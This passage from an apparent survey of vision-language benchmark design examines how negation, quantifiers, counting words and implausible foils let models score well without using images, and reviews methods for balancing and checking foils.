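Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, put the negation in the question instead. They made 7,379 questions by having GPT-4o negate existing ones, such as turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" They kept the correct answer and one wrong answer from each original question and swapped which one counts as correct. Every question has a negation, so a model can't use its presence to pick the right answer. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of the 20 models, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones.

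However, swapping the answers doesn't remove clues in the options. Suppose a blind model can guess 60% of the original answers because the correct option sounds more likely. It will get 40% of the negated questions right if it ignores "not", and 60% if it understands "not" and chooses the other option. A model that ignores "not" therefore averages 50% across both versions, so they are worth reporting together. Neither NegVQA nor NegBench gives a blind score in the main text of its paper, so it's hard to say how much their questions reveal about the answers.

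A builder can also correct for an imbalance when scoring. *Know "No" Better* (2025) tests CLIP on photographs of faces with a pair of prompts for each of 40 attributes. For glasses, one prompt describes someone who has them on, and the other describes someone "not wearing" them. If only one person in ten wears glasses, always choosing "not wearing" gives an accuracy of 90%. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it. Always choosing "not wearing" scores 50% on this measure.

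### "All" and "some"

Quantifiers can also give the answer away, because a statement with "all" is true of fewer images than the same statement with "some". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) describes a test that uses both words with images in which every object has a property and with images in which only some do. For example, it asks whether all blocks are blue when five are blue and three are orange.

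A test can pair every kind of image with both "all" and "some" and still let a model score above chance without seeing the images. For example, suppose four images show eight blocks each, with eight, five, three and zero blue blocks. "All the blocks are blue" is true of one image, and "Some of the blocks are blue" is true of three, if "some" doesn't exclude "all". A blind model that rejects every "all" sentence and accepts every "some" sentence is right in six of the eight cases. The builder has to choose images so that the sentences with each quantifier are true half of the time.

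This is easiest with artificial images. *TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) used "all", "some" and "only" together with their opposites "not all", "none" and "not only", and generated each scene to suit the sentence. A builder can therefore decide in advance how often each quantifier is true. Adding the opposites does not by itself balance the answers, because "not all" is true of three of the four images above, and a model that always accepts it would be right about those three.

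### Questions that the image cannot answer

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when the image lacks the necessary information. Builders often make the unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones, and the edit can become a shortcut. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained small classifiers to recognize unanswerable items from the text alone or from the image alone. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, which is 50% for guessing.

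The table shows six test sets from two benchmarks, MM-UPD (whose sets begin with "MM") and TUBench.

| Test set | AUROC, text only | AUROC, image only |
|---|---|---|
| MMAAD | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| MMIASD | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| UVQA | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| UGeoQA | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| MMIVQD | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| UTabMWP | 50.0% | 100.0% |

In each of these sets, the clue is in either the text or the image, apparently whichever one the builders changed. He and Chen attribute the near-perfect text scores on MMAAD and MMIASD to missing answer options or stock templates, so wording is only part of the cause. In UTabMWP, the builders blanked out cells in pictures of tables, and the blanks reveal the answer. In MMIVQD, they paired questions with random images from other sources. UNK-VQA also contains edited questions and images but leaks less, with the text-only classifier reaching just 50.9% and the image-only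 one 53.2%.

VALSE's remedy for "exactly one" should also work for these tests. The builder could make the same edit where it doesn't change the answer, by deleting a wrong option from each answerable question or blanking out a table cell that the question doesn't need. Missing options or empty cells would then be equally common in answerable and unanswerable questions.

He and Chen used unedited photographs for their benchmark, VAD-R, and discarded questions that a text-only classifier could answer from the wording alone. On the finished test set, a text-only classifier is right 48.2% of the time. It uses the same language-model features as the one used for filtering, so a different model might still find clues in the wording.

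## Balancing number classes and separating counting from exposure

A builder can keep "no" or "exactly one" from revealing which sentence is the foil by using each phrase equally often in captions and foils. Number words need the same balance, but a good counting test should also show whether a model that fails on large numbers just favours small ones or can't count that high.

### How often models meet each number

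Counting is the clearest case of exposure bias because small numbers dominate the material that models learn from. In the training set of Visual7W, which asks questions about photographs, 78% of the answers to "how many" questions were 0, 1, 2 or 3, and only 1% were 7 (Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues, 2020, *Seeing past words*). *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine video benchmarks that include counting questions. The median correct answer was 5 or less in every one, and the three most common numbers covered 45% to 93% of the videos, depending on the benchmark.

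Captions often give no number. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched training data for number words and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 1.7% of captions in LAION-2B, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, include a count of something visible, compared with 10.4% in COCO. They argue that people write no more than a reader needs, and "a group of cats" usually serves as well as "six cats". In a trial with 100 photographs, 23 captions included a count when annotators followed COCO's instructions, and 43 did when the instructions asked for object counts.

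Rarity also affects how well a model learns a concept. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency in the training data raises accuracy by about the same number of points. The paper measured classification and image retrieval, so applying this trend to number words is an extrapolation.

Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, including 1,000 for each number from 2 to 10. Its accuracy on a roughly balanced counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data. It is unclear how much of the gain came from balancing the numbers, because the amount of counting data also increased.

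### The 2020 counting probe

Parcalabescu and colleagues used templates to turn the Visual7W questions into statements. "How many magnets are on the bottom of the fridge?" became four statements with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, one of them correct. The researchers then divided the questions in three ways:

- The standard split kept the natural frequencies.
- The hard split kept at most 200 questions for each number in each of the training, validation and test sets, which mostly thinned out the small numbers.
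- In the interpolated split, the models trained on questions with even answers and took a test on questions with odd answers.

The table shows pairwise accuracy on the statements. ViLBERT is the predecessor of 12-in-1 and had trained only on captions from the web.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 57.0% | 55.9% | – |
| LXMERT | 72.8% | 64.4% | – |
| 12-in-1 | 75.4% | 72.6% | – |
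| ViLBERT, fine-tuned on the probe | 76.7% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| 12-in-1, fine-tuned on the probe | 83.3% | 77.5% | 13.5% |

Every model does worse on the hard split than on the standard one, as expected if they favour common numbers. But the hard split also has a larger share of photographs with many objects, which are harder to count. The fine-tuned models may also have done worse because the hard split left them only 1,545 training questions instead of 6,001.

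A second experiment, in which LXMERT had to fill in the hidden number in each correct statement, gives more direct evidence of a preference. LXMERT got 86.2% of the ones and 81.9% of the twos right, but only 15.6% of the threes and 0.4% of the fives. It never got a number from seven to thirteen right. On the hard split, 51% of its wrong answers were "two", including its answer for the seven visible sides of an octagon.

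These figures also show how average accuracy depends on the mix of numbers. LXMERT's overall accuracy fell from 55.0% on the standard split to 31.5% on the hard one, although its accuracy on each number hardly changed. The average fell because the hard split had fewer ones and twos.

Small sets are also easier to count, so good results on small numbers don't prove that frequency is the cause. But frequency does seem to matter for a version of LXMERT with further training on question answering, which was right for 28.6% of photographs of twelve objects, compared with 10.0% for eleven and 4.0% for seven. Twelve objects are harder to count than seven, but "12" is a common answer in that model's training data. These percentages are rough because the test has only a few dozen photographs with such large numbers.

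### How training on even numbers led to scores below chance

The fine-tuned models scored between 11% and 18% on the interpolated split across the statement and question-and-answer formats. A model that had learned nothing about odd numbers should have scored about 50%, so these models must have learned something that was systematically wrong on the test.

The models probably learned this from the foils. If the foils mixed odd and even numbers, as in the magnet example, a training question with the answer 4 would have the foils 2, 3 and 5. An even number could then be right or wrong in training, but an odd number would always be wrong. A model could correctly reject every training statement with an odd number without looking at the photograph.

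The correct numbers on the test are all odd, so a model following this rule rejects every correct statement. Suppose the answer is 3 and the foils are 2, 4 and 5. A model that prefers even numbers gets the comparisons with 2 and 4 wrong and guesses between 3 and 5. On average it gets one comparison in six right, or about 17%, which is close to the observed scores. The single judgements also fit this rule, since the models accepted almost none of the correct statements but, as their accuracy implies, about a third of the foils.

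Parcalabescu and colleagues intended the split to test whether the models were learning to count. The low scores show that the models relied on a rule about number words. Because the training set made counting unnecessary, the scores don't show whether the models could have learned to count odd numbers. A fairer version would use only even foils in training and only odd foils in the test. The models would then first see odd numbers in the test, without having learned to treat them as wrong.

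### VALSE's three counting tests

A year later, VALSE included three counting tests from the same source, this time with one foil per caption and no fine-tuning. In the small-numbers test, captions and foils use only the numbers 0 to 3. The balanced test uses a wider range, limits the items per number, and gives captions and foils roughly the same mix of numbers. In the adversarial test, every caption has a number of 4 or more and every foil has a number from 0 to 3. After human validation, the tests have 900, 868 and 691 items, respectively.

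The comparison between them is supposed to separate counting from exposure, because different kinds of model should produce different patterns.

| Behaviour | Small numbers | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the more common number | about 50% | about 50% | about 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 50% in the second row holds only if the builder balances each pair of numbers in both directions, as with prepositions. It is not enough for each number to be the correct answer as often as it is the foil. If the items were "one" with the foil "two", "two" with the foil "three", and "three" with the foil "one", a model that always picks the smaller number would get two of the three right.

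The next table shows the actual results, including blind scores. The LLaMA2-13B scores come from Udandarao and colleagues and use the average log-probability per token.

| Model | Small numbers | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.2% | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| CLIP | 62.5% | 62.1% | 57.5% |
| ViLBERT | 62.9% | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| 12-in-1 | 80.2% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-1, text only | 48.7% | 51.2% | 69.5% |
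| GPT-2, text only | 49.8% | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B, text only | 48.6% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

LXMERT's results fit the exposure account well. It scores highest where all the numbers are common, and on the adversarial items it scores below the range of about 46% to 54% expected from guessing. These results also agree with its bias toward "two" in the 2020 probe. CLIP drops five points from the small-numbers test to the adversarial one. The drop is in the expected direction, but sampling alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty.

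ViLBERT does not fit this pattern, because its adversarial score is 11 points higher than its small-numbers score, so it can't have a strong preference for common numbers. It is also unlikely to be good at counting large sets, since it scores only 58.6% on the balanced test. When it judges the adversarial sentences one at a time, it gets only 51.8% right, so its adversarial score of 73.7% comes from small score differences between sentences that it mostly classifies the same way. 12-in-1 scores about the same on all three tests, as a model with some ability to count and no strong preference for common numbers would.

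### Why the adversarial test rewards a preference for large numbers

The adversarial test penalizes a preference for smaller numbers by always putting the larger number in the caption. A model that always chooses the larger number therefore scores 100% without the image.

GPT-1 and LLaMA2-13B appear to have such a preference. Both score almost 70% on the adversarial items but about 50% on the other two tests, where a preference among numbers mostly cancels out. One possible reason is that "There are 0 zebras" is an odd thing to write, and a model scores higher on these items by rejecting every "0". GPT-2 has a slight preference in the opposite direction. CLIP scores 57.5% with the photographs, which is lower than two of the three scores without them.

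A low score on this test is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. LXMERT's 42.6% can hardly come from counting, but ViLBERT's 73.7% might come from using the photographs, from a bias toward larger numbers, or from both.

VALSE's counting statements are also ambiguous because they don't contain "exactly". Every adversarial foil has a smaller number than its caption, so the foil is still true if the number means "at least", as with "a flower" in the vase item. Most people evidently read the numbers as exact, since 691 of the 756 candidates passed the human check, but adding "exactly" to both the caption and the foil would remove the doubt.

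### Crossing frequency with correctness

The adversarial test covers only items with a rare number in the caption and a common one in the foil. A fuller design would include all four combinations of common and rare numbers in the caption and foil.

Suppose the builder chooses 2 and 3 as common numbers and 7 and 8 as rare ones, and finds 50 photographs for each number. Each photograph appears in two items, one with a common foil and one with a rare foil. For example, a photograph of seven boats gets the foil "eight" in one item and "two" or "three" in the other. This gives 400 items, 100 for each combination of common or rare answer and common or rare foil. Within each pair of numbers, each number is the correct answer equally often. The table shows how different kinds of model would score.

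| Caption and foil | Counts correctly | Picks the common number | Picks the larger number | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Common, rare | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rare, common | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rare, rare | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All items | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No fixed preference among the numbers can raise the overall score above 50%, and the two middle rows show which way a model leans. They also allow an estimate of how strongly it leans. Let g be the share of items on which the photograph settles the model's answer, and let b be the probability that it picks the common number on the rest. Then

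accuracy with a common caption and a rare foil = g + (1 − g) × b

accuracy with a rare caption and a common foil = g + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

The average of the two is (1 + g) / 2. If a model scores 85% on the first kind and 45% on the second, the average is 65%, so g is 30%. The first equation then gives a b of about 79%. The model answers 30% of the items from the photograph and picks the common number about four times out of five on the rest, which its score on the first kind alone would not show.

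VALSE has no items with a common caption and a rare foil, but its balanced test can stand in for the average. On that basis, LXMERT picks the smaller number in about 76% of the adversarial items it doesn't decide from the photograph, CLIP in about 56%, 12-in-1 in about 49% and ViLBERT in about 32%. These estimates are rough because they assume that each model decides the same share of items from the photograph in both tests. That share may differ, since larger sets are harder to count but nine is easier to tell from two than from eight.

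This design is constrained mainly by how few photographs show the rare numbers of objects. Seven is the correct number in about 1% of the 3,622 correct statements in the 2020 probe's standard test set, or about 36 items, so the builder would have to find more photographs elsewhere or generate images.

### Separating frequency from size

The four combinations don't fully separate exposure from counting difficulty, because seven is both rarer and larger than two. A low score on "seven" versus "eight" could mean that the training data had few examples of these numbers, or that the model can't count that many objects. The builder can separate these explanations by comparing neighbouring numbers, which are about equally hard to count but may differ in how often they appear in the training data.

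Chapus and colleagues built such a test from computer-generated videos of cubes or spheres. It has 100 videos for each of 26 numbers between 5 and 50, mostly in consecutive runs such as 18 to 22. The models receive ten frames and answer with a number, without a caption or foil. Of the 16 models, Gemini-3.1-pro did best, with 27.6% of its answers exactly right, and GPT-5.4 reached 25.7%. People who saw the same frames for a subset of 104 videos averaged 90.8%.

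LLaVA-Video-7B scored 26.8%, nearly as much as Gemini-3.1-pro, while giving only 16 different answers across 2,600 videos. Five numbers (20, 30, 50, 12 and 10) made up about 80% of its answers. It was right on 95% of the videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but on none of those with 40, because it never answered "40". Difficulty can't explain this pattern. When the true number was not one of its common answers, the model usually gave the nearest one that was.

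A preference for small numbers is therefore only one form of the bias. The numbers LLaVA-Video-7B gives most often are mostly round, and round numbers are plausibly more common in text. GPT-5.4's answers are harder to explain. Its accuracy falls from 95% at 5 objects to 7% at 20, roughly as expected when counting gets harder, and 70.5% of its answers are within 10% of the true number. But it also answers "39" far more often than the neighbouring numbers and "30" far less often. The video tests reveal these preferences but not their causes, and the frequency of numbers in training data may not fully explain them.

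The builder of a foil test shouldn't rely on a single division into common and rare numbers. If "20" is always the foil for "19", a model biased toward round numbers gets every such item wrong, and if the roles are reversed, it gets them all right. Using each number in a pair as both the correct answer and the foil protects against biases the builder doesn't know about.

### Familiar objects with an unusual number of parts

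A model may also infer the number from the type of object. Dogs have four legs, so a model can answer "four" without counting. Several recent studies test this with altered images.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and made similar changes to logos, flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini-2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 2.12% accuracy on the altered animals. Across all seven kinds of image in the benchmark, which also include optical illusions, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved similarly.

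The models do not seem to have trouble seeing the extra leg, since a simple classifier trained on the output of their image encoders judged the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. However, the animal pictures have a weakness like that of VALSE's adversarial test. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model could score 100% without counting by recognizing the animal and adding one to its usual number of legs.

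*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) varied the changes more, adding some parts and removing others. It has 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. In a four-option test, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time.

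Accuracy on the normal images overstates how well the models count. On the altered images, accuracy falls from 69% when the correct number is two to 20% when it is seven or more. Accuracy on the normal images does not decline in this way, presumably because the models can recall the number instead of counting.

This bias differs from a general preference for common small numbers. If a dog is missing a leg, a preference for small numbers favours "three", the correct answer. Models with that preference should therefore do better when a part is missing than when one is added, but Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite. The models wrongly gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. In these images, what the models have learned about the object evidently affects their answers more than any preference for small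 numbers.

A blind test can miss this shortcut. When the researchers replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, accuracy and bias hardly changed, so the models must have recognized the animal in the picture. A blind model that reads only "How many legs does this animal have?" can't tell which animal is meant, so it may score near chance on a test that models with access to the image pass by recognizing the animal and recalling how many legs it usually has.

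Warning the models that some images might be altered raised their average accuracy on the altered images by only 4.3 points, and blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same effect. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

Some errors of this kind come from patterns in the image rather than from training. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which the number of shapes per cell follows a pattern invented for the test, except in one cell. The models gave the right number for that cell only 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers continued the pattern. The models could not have learned this pattern beforehand, so they must have picked it up from the rest of the image.

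A test with altered images should also include the normal versions, so that a model can't score well by always rejecting the usual number. The two scores should be reported separately. On CounterCount, Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of the normal images and 47.5% of the altered ones, and an average of 72.2% would hide the difference.

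## Writing foils that are plausible and still false

A builder can balance every noun, quantifier and number in a test and still write implausible foils. Counting words can't reveal this plausibility bias, because the words in an absurd sentence may all be common in captions. Writing more plausible foils would reduce the bias, but those foils are also more likely to be true of the photograph, and an item whose foil is true has no wrong answer.

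### Foils made by rule

ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, benchmarks from 2022 and 2023, test whether a model understands how objects, attributes and relations combine. Software made their foils by fixed rules. VL-CheckList replaces words with others of the same type. ARO swaps two words or shuffles the whole sentence. CREPE replaces words, swaps them, or adds "no" or "not".

Such rules ignore meaning. Swapping the nouns in a caption about a horse eating grass produces "The grass is eating the horse", a foil in ARO. Hsieh and colleagues collected more examples, including "Sheep is hardwood" from VL-CheckList and "Right has word another word" from CREPE. Shuffling the words gives sentences like "Books the looking at people are". Some of these foils are ungrammatical, while others are grammatical but make no sense, so a grammar checker alone would miss many of them.

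To measure both faults, Hsieh and colleagues used two existing text models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar scorer, which estimates whether a sentence is well formed. For each item, they counted the text with the higher score as the model's answer. They compared these blind answers with those of 17 CLIP models that received the images.

| Test | Vera, blind | Grammar scorer, blind | Best of 17 CLIP models |
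|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30K) | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
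| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Vera beats all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tests. The exception is VL-CheckList's object test, probably because CLIP is best at recognizing objects. The grammar scorer beats all 17 models on four tests. Chance is below 50% on the CREPE and word-order tests because they have several foils per caption.

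The CLIP models evidently relied less on plausibility than Vera does, since most of their scores would otherwise have been higher. But a model could score much higher on these tests without getting any better at using images. On CREPE's swapped words, for example, a model that judged plausibility as well as Vera would score more than twice as high as the best CLIP model.

An ordinary language model can do even better than the two specialized scorers. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2 large, without images, scores 97% to 98% on ARO's word-order tests and beats every image-based method in the paper on ARO's relation and attribute tests.

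### Replacements from a masked language model

Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to avoid absurd foils in VALSE by taking replacements from masked language models, which predict hidden words from the rest of a sentence. For the spatial relations items, they hid the preposition in a caption and used SpanBERT to generate replacements of one to three words. They took the highest-ranked replacement that differed from the original and occurred as a preposition elsewhere in the captions. They then scored each foil with the grammar component of GRUEN, an automatic measure of text quality, and kept only foils that scored at least 0.8. For the action items, they used a related model, BERT, to generate replacement verbs.

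Plausibility bias remained in the foils. Without the images, GPT-1 and GPT-2 scored 75% to 77% on spatial relations and 72% to 77% on swapped participants, higher than any of the five vision-language models scored with the images. On replaced verbs, GPT-1 and GPT-2 scored 65.4% and 66.8%, below CLIP's 75.6%.

One reason is that a masked language model only ranks the candidates. The original word is often the best fit, and the builder has to exclude it. If the model gives "on" a probability of 90% and the best permitted alternative 3%, that alternative becomes the foil, although the caption is 30 times as likely. In one VALSE item, a baby elephant walks "under" a larger elephant in the caption and "on" it in the foil. In another, an airplane is "letting off" white smoke in the caption and "letting in" white smoke in the foil. The grammar threshold doesn't remove such foils because they are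 grammatical.

Foils that swap the participants are even harder to make plausible, because most verbs restrict who or what can perform the action. Test builders therefore need captions in which either participant could do the action, such as "a man shouts at a woman."

### Foils written by a chat model

For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the foils. To replace a word, they used three separate prompts:

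1. ChatGPT finds the objects, attributes or relations in the caption, and one is picked at random.
2. It proposes a replacement. The researchers set a high sampling temperature for this step, which makes the output more varied.
3. It writes the new sentence, at a temperature of zero to keep the output stable.

ChatGPT must write a fluent, logical sentence that describes a scene as different as possible from the original. Each prompt includes at least seven worked examples. For swaps, ChatGPT must first check whether two phrases in the caption can sensibly change places, and it writes a foil only if they can. A third kind of foil adds an object or attribute to the caption. The researchers left out shuffled sentences because they are rarely fluent.

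For a caption about a woman standing behind a fence and looking at an elephant, the rule-based swap has the fence standing behind the woman, while ChatGPT's version has the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. A human judge compared 100 pairs of swapped foils and found that ChatGPT's made more sense in 68 cases and the rule-based ones in 4, with 28 ties. ChatGPT's advantage was smaller for foils made by replacing words, at 29 to 11 with 60 ties.

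The instruction to make the scene as different as possible makes a foil more likely to be false, but also easier to reject from the image. In one item, "Two adult bears" becomes "A flock of ducks", which hardly tests fine visual distinctions. The best CLIP model scores 96.9% on SugarCrepe's replaced objects, close to the human score of 100%. On swapped objects, where the foil has to reuse what is in the caption, no CLIP model scores above 67.5%.

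Good instructions don't guarantee that captions and foils are equally plausible, so Hsieh and colleagues also resampled the items until Vera and the grammar scorer performed at chance. However, *Whispers from the Neighbors* reports that GPT-2 large scores 44.4% on SugarCrepe, which is too far below 50% to be luck on 7,512 items. A blind model that always chose the sentence to which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability would therefore score about 55.6%. This may be because ChatGPT tends to write about typical scenes, while real photographs also show unusual ones. Sentence length may also contribute, since more than a third of the foils add words. Whatever the cause, making foils more plausible can go too far, so that the less likely sentence is more often the correct one.

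### When a plausible foil is true

A caption mentions only part of what a photograph shows, so a sentence can differ from the caption and still be true. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" produces a plausible sentence that is true if the child is a girl. Added details carry the same risk. One example in their prompts turns "three people riding horses" into "three elderly people riding horses", but the original caption doesn't indicate the riders' ages.

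More detailed records of an image reduce the risk that a foil is true, but don't remove it. Dönmez and colleagues, who made foils from scene graphs, found that the graphs list few of the relations in an image, so a foil may state a relation that is missing from the graph but visible in the image.

Some edits don't change a caption's meaning. If a dog is next to a cat, the cat is also next to the dog. The pipeline in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) therefore swaps two objects only when the relation between them is asymmetric, as in "person riding horse". The language model that writes its foils sees only the caption, so the candidates for the evaluation set still have to go through checks against the image and manual verification.

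VALSE's builders used natural language inference to catch some true foils automatically. They gave an inference model the caption as the premise and the foil as the hypothesis. If the caption entails the foil, the foil is useless, because any image that fits the caption must also fit the foil. Parcalabescu and colleagues illustrate the three possible results with the caption "A mother scolds her son":

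| Foil | Relation to the caption | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| A mother talks to her son. | Entailed | Useless, since it is true whenever the caption is |
| A mother camps with her son. | Neutral | Usable only if the image shows it to be false |
| A mother encourages her son. | Contradiction | Good |

The researchers checked samples of the model's labels by hand. For spatial relations, they found 2 errors among 30 labels. For plurals, the contradiction labels were all correct, but a third of the entailment labels and 11% of the neutral ones were wrong. They kept only the contradictions in both sets. This cautious rule also discards usable foils, since a neutral foil like the one about camping would be false of most photographs of a mother scolding her son.

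For actions, the contradiction labels were again all correct, but up to 97.1% of the entailment labels were wrong. The filter would have thrown out many good foils, so the researchers dropped it for these items. Instead, they used WordNet, a lexical database, to exclude replacement verbs that were synonyms of the original or more general or more specific versions of it. Human judges then had to catch any bad foils that remained.

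### What human judges can catch

In VALSE's human check, three crowd workers judged each item. They saw the image with the caption and the foil in a balanced order, with the differing words in bold, and didn't know which sentence was the caption. They could answer that the first, the second, both or neither described the image, or that they couldn't tell. The options "both" and "neither" help reveal foils that are also true and captions that are wrong, which a forced choice between the two sentences would hide.

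Parcalabescu and colleagues recruited the workers through a trial on items that the researchers had already labelled. They kept 63 people who had preferred the caption to the foil at least 70% of the time. At least two of the three workers chose only the caption for the 87.7% of items that passed, and all three did so for 73.6%.

The pass rate doesn't show how widely worker agreement varied between types of foil. Of the 535 spatial relations items that passed, 214, or 40%, had one dissenting worker. For swapped participants, the share was 20%. This is probably because prepositions are often vague, whereas a swap such as "a prize unveils people" is clearly false.

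The check tends to favour absurd foils because the workers judged only whether each sentence was true of the image, and absurd sentences are the easiest to recognize as false. Removing disputed items may therefore leave a less plausible set of foils. To avoid this, the judges could also rate each sentence for plausibility before they see the image, and the builder could compare the ratings of the remaining captions and foils.

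Hsieh and colleagues checked SugarCrepe's generated foils against the images by hand and removed those that were true. People later scored 97% to 100% on each of its seven foil types, so few faulty items can remain.

### Training on foils, tested again

Better foils also changed what researchers could conclude about the popular method used to train NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to tell captions from rule-made foils. NegCLIP did well on the older benchmarks, apparently because it understood sentence structure better.

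To test this, Hsieh and colleagues used ARO's and CREPE's rules to make foils for captions from COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's captions. Each item in both tests paired one caption with one foil, so chance accuracy was 50%. They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions, either alone or with one kind of rule-made foil.

| Fine-tuning | Rule-made foils: replaced | Rule-made foils: swapped | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe: added |
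|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| Captions only | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| With replaced-word foils | 94.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| With swapped-word foils | 82.9% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training on swapped-word foils raised accuracy on rule-made swaps by 25.7 points over fine-tuning on captions alone, but raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps by only 5.4 points. Training on negated foils raised accuracy on negated foils from 61.2% to 99.5% but changed every SugarCrepe score by less than a point. Fine-tuning on captions alone improved the SugarCrepe scores by 4 to 10.5 points, more than adding any kind of foil did.

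Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit the oddities of rule-made foils. The best fine-tuned model is still 23 points behind people on SugarCrepe's swaps, which counts against the simpler explanation that SugarCrepe leaves less room for improvement. Learning to recognize particular kinds of edit, rather than odd sentences in general, wouldn't explain why training on replaced words also raised accuracy by 21 points on rule-made swaps and by 25 on shuffled sentences. Running the fine-tuned models with mismatched images would test Hsieh and colleagues' conclusion more directly.

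The small gains on SugarCrepe may still be real. *AUTO-COMP* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) used generated images of coloured objects to test three models trained on foils. When the foil swapped the colours of two objects on a white background, the original CLIP scored 55.2% and the three models scored 59.5% to 64.2%. When the foils also included captions that repeat an object or a colour, the original scored 34.3% and the others only 35.1% to 37.5%. The training seems to have helped mostly with the kind of edit it included.

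### Matching likelihoods in 2026 benchmarks

Benchmark builders now have more capable models for writing foils, and some compare each foil's likelihood with its caption's. *Where Does Composition Break?* introduces SCoDA, a benchmark that takes candidate replacements from three sources: alternatives suggested by the language model Qwen2.5, words T5 uses to fill in the blank from context, and frequent words from the Visual Genome image annotations. Software then removes synonyms, look-alikes such as "cup" and "mug", and anything already in the image's scene graph.

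Two language models score the remaining sentences. A foil stays only if its log-likelihood, averaged over the two models, is within 5 nats of the caption's for objects and attributes, or within 8 for relations. Nats are natural-log units, so a difference of 5 means one sentence is about 148 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 8 means it is about 2,981 times as likely. These limits exclude the most absurd foils but still allow large differences in likelihood.

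Limiting the size of the difference also doesn't control its direction. If every foil were 3 nats less likely than its caption, all of them would pass, and a blind model that always picks the likelier sentence would score 100%. The foils need to be likelier than their captions about half the time. SCoDA's foils were therefore also chosen from the remaining candidates to balance the two models' preferences.

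Even after this, the text still helped other models pick out the true caption. GPT-2, which had no part in choosing the foils, preferred it in up to 75% of comparisons, and Vera did so in up to 72%. Both preferred it most often for relations. After the builders removed more items to balance the set, the three text-only models used for this step each preferred the true caption between 48% and 52% of the time. Three people then checked a random 1% of the items and chose the correct caption about 94% of the time. Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every item, but any faulty foils outside the sample remain in the test.

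Using several language models to write the wrong answers may also help. *SUREON* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of surgical reasoning, reports a blind score of 57.7% with its original wrong answers and 40.1% with wrong answers from a mix of language models. Chance is 25%, so the new wrong answers removed about half of the advantage over guessing.

Sbrolli and colleagues avoid much of the problem by choosing the scene before making the image. Their software combines objects with colours or positions, a language model or a template turns each combination into a caption, and an image generator draws the scene. Software then swaps the colours or the objects to make the foil, which keeps the sentence the same length. Neither sentence has to be more plausible, because a monitor can be red and a bicycle blue as easily as the reverse. Without the images, the language model Gemma 3 scored 51.2%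 on the two-object swaps, where chance is 50%.

The image generator can still reintroduce plausibility bias. Sbrolli and colleagues discard images that don't match their captions, and more scenes with "over" passed this check than scenes with "under". Rare colours such as magenta also passed less often. The remaining true captions may therefore describe more typical scenes than the builders chose. Gemma's score suggests the effect is small, but Gemma also wrote some of the captions and checked the images, so a blind test with an unrelated model would be more convincing.

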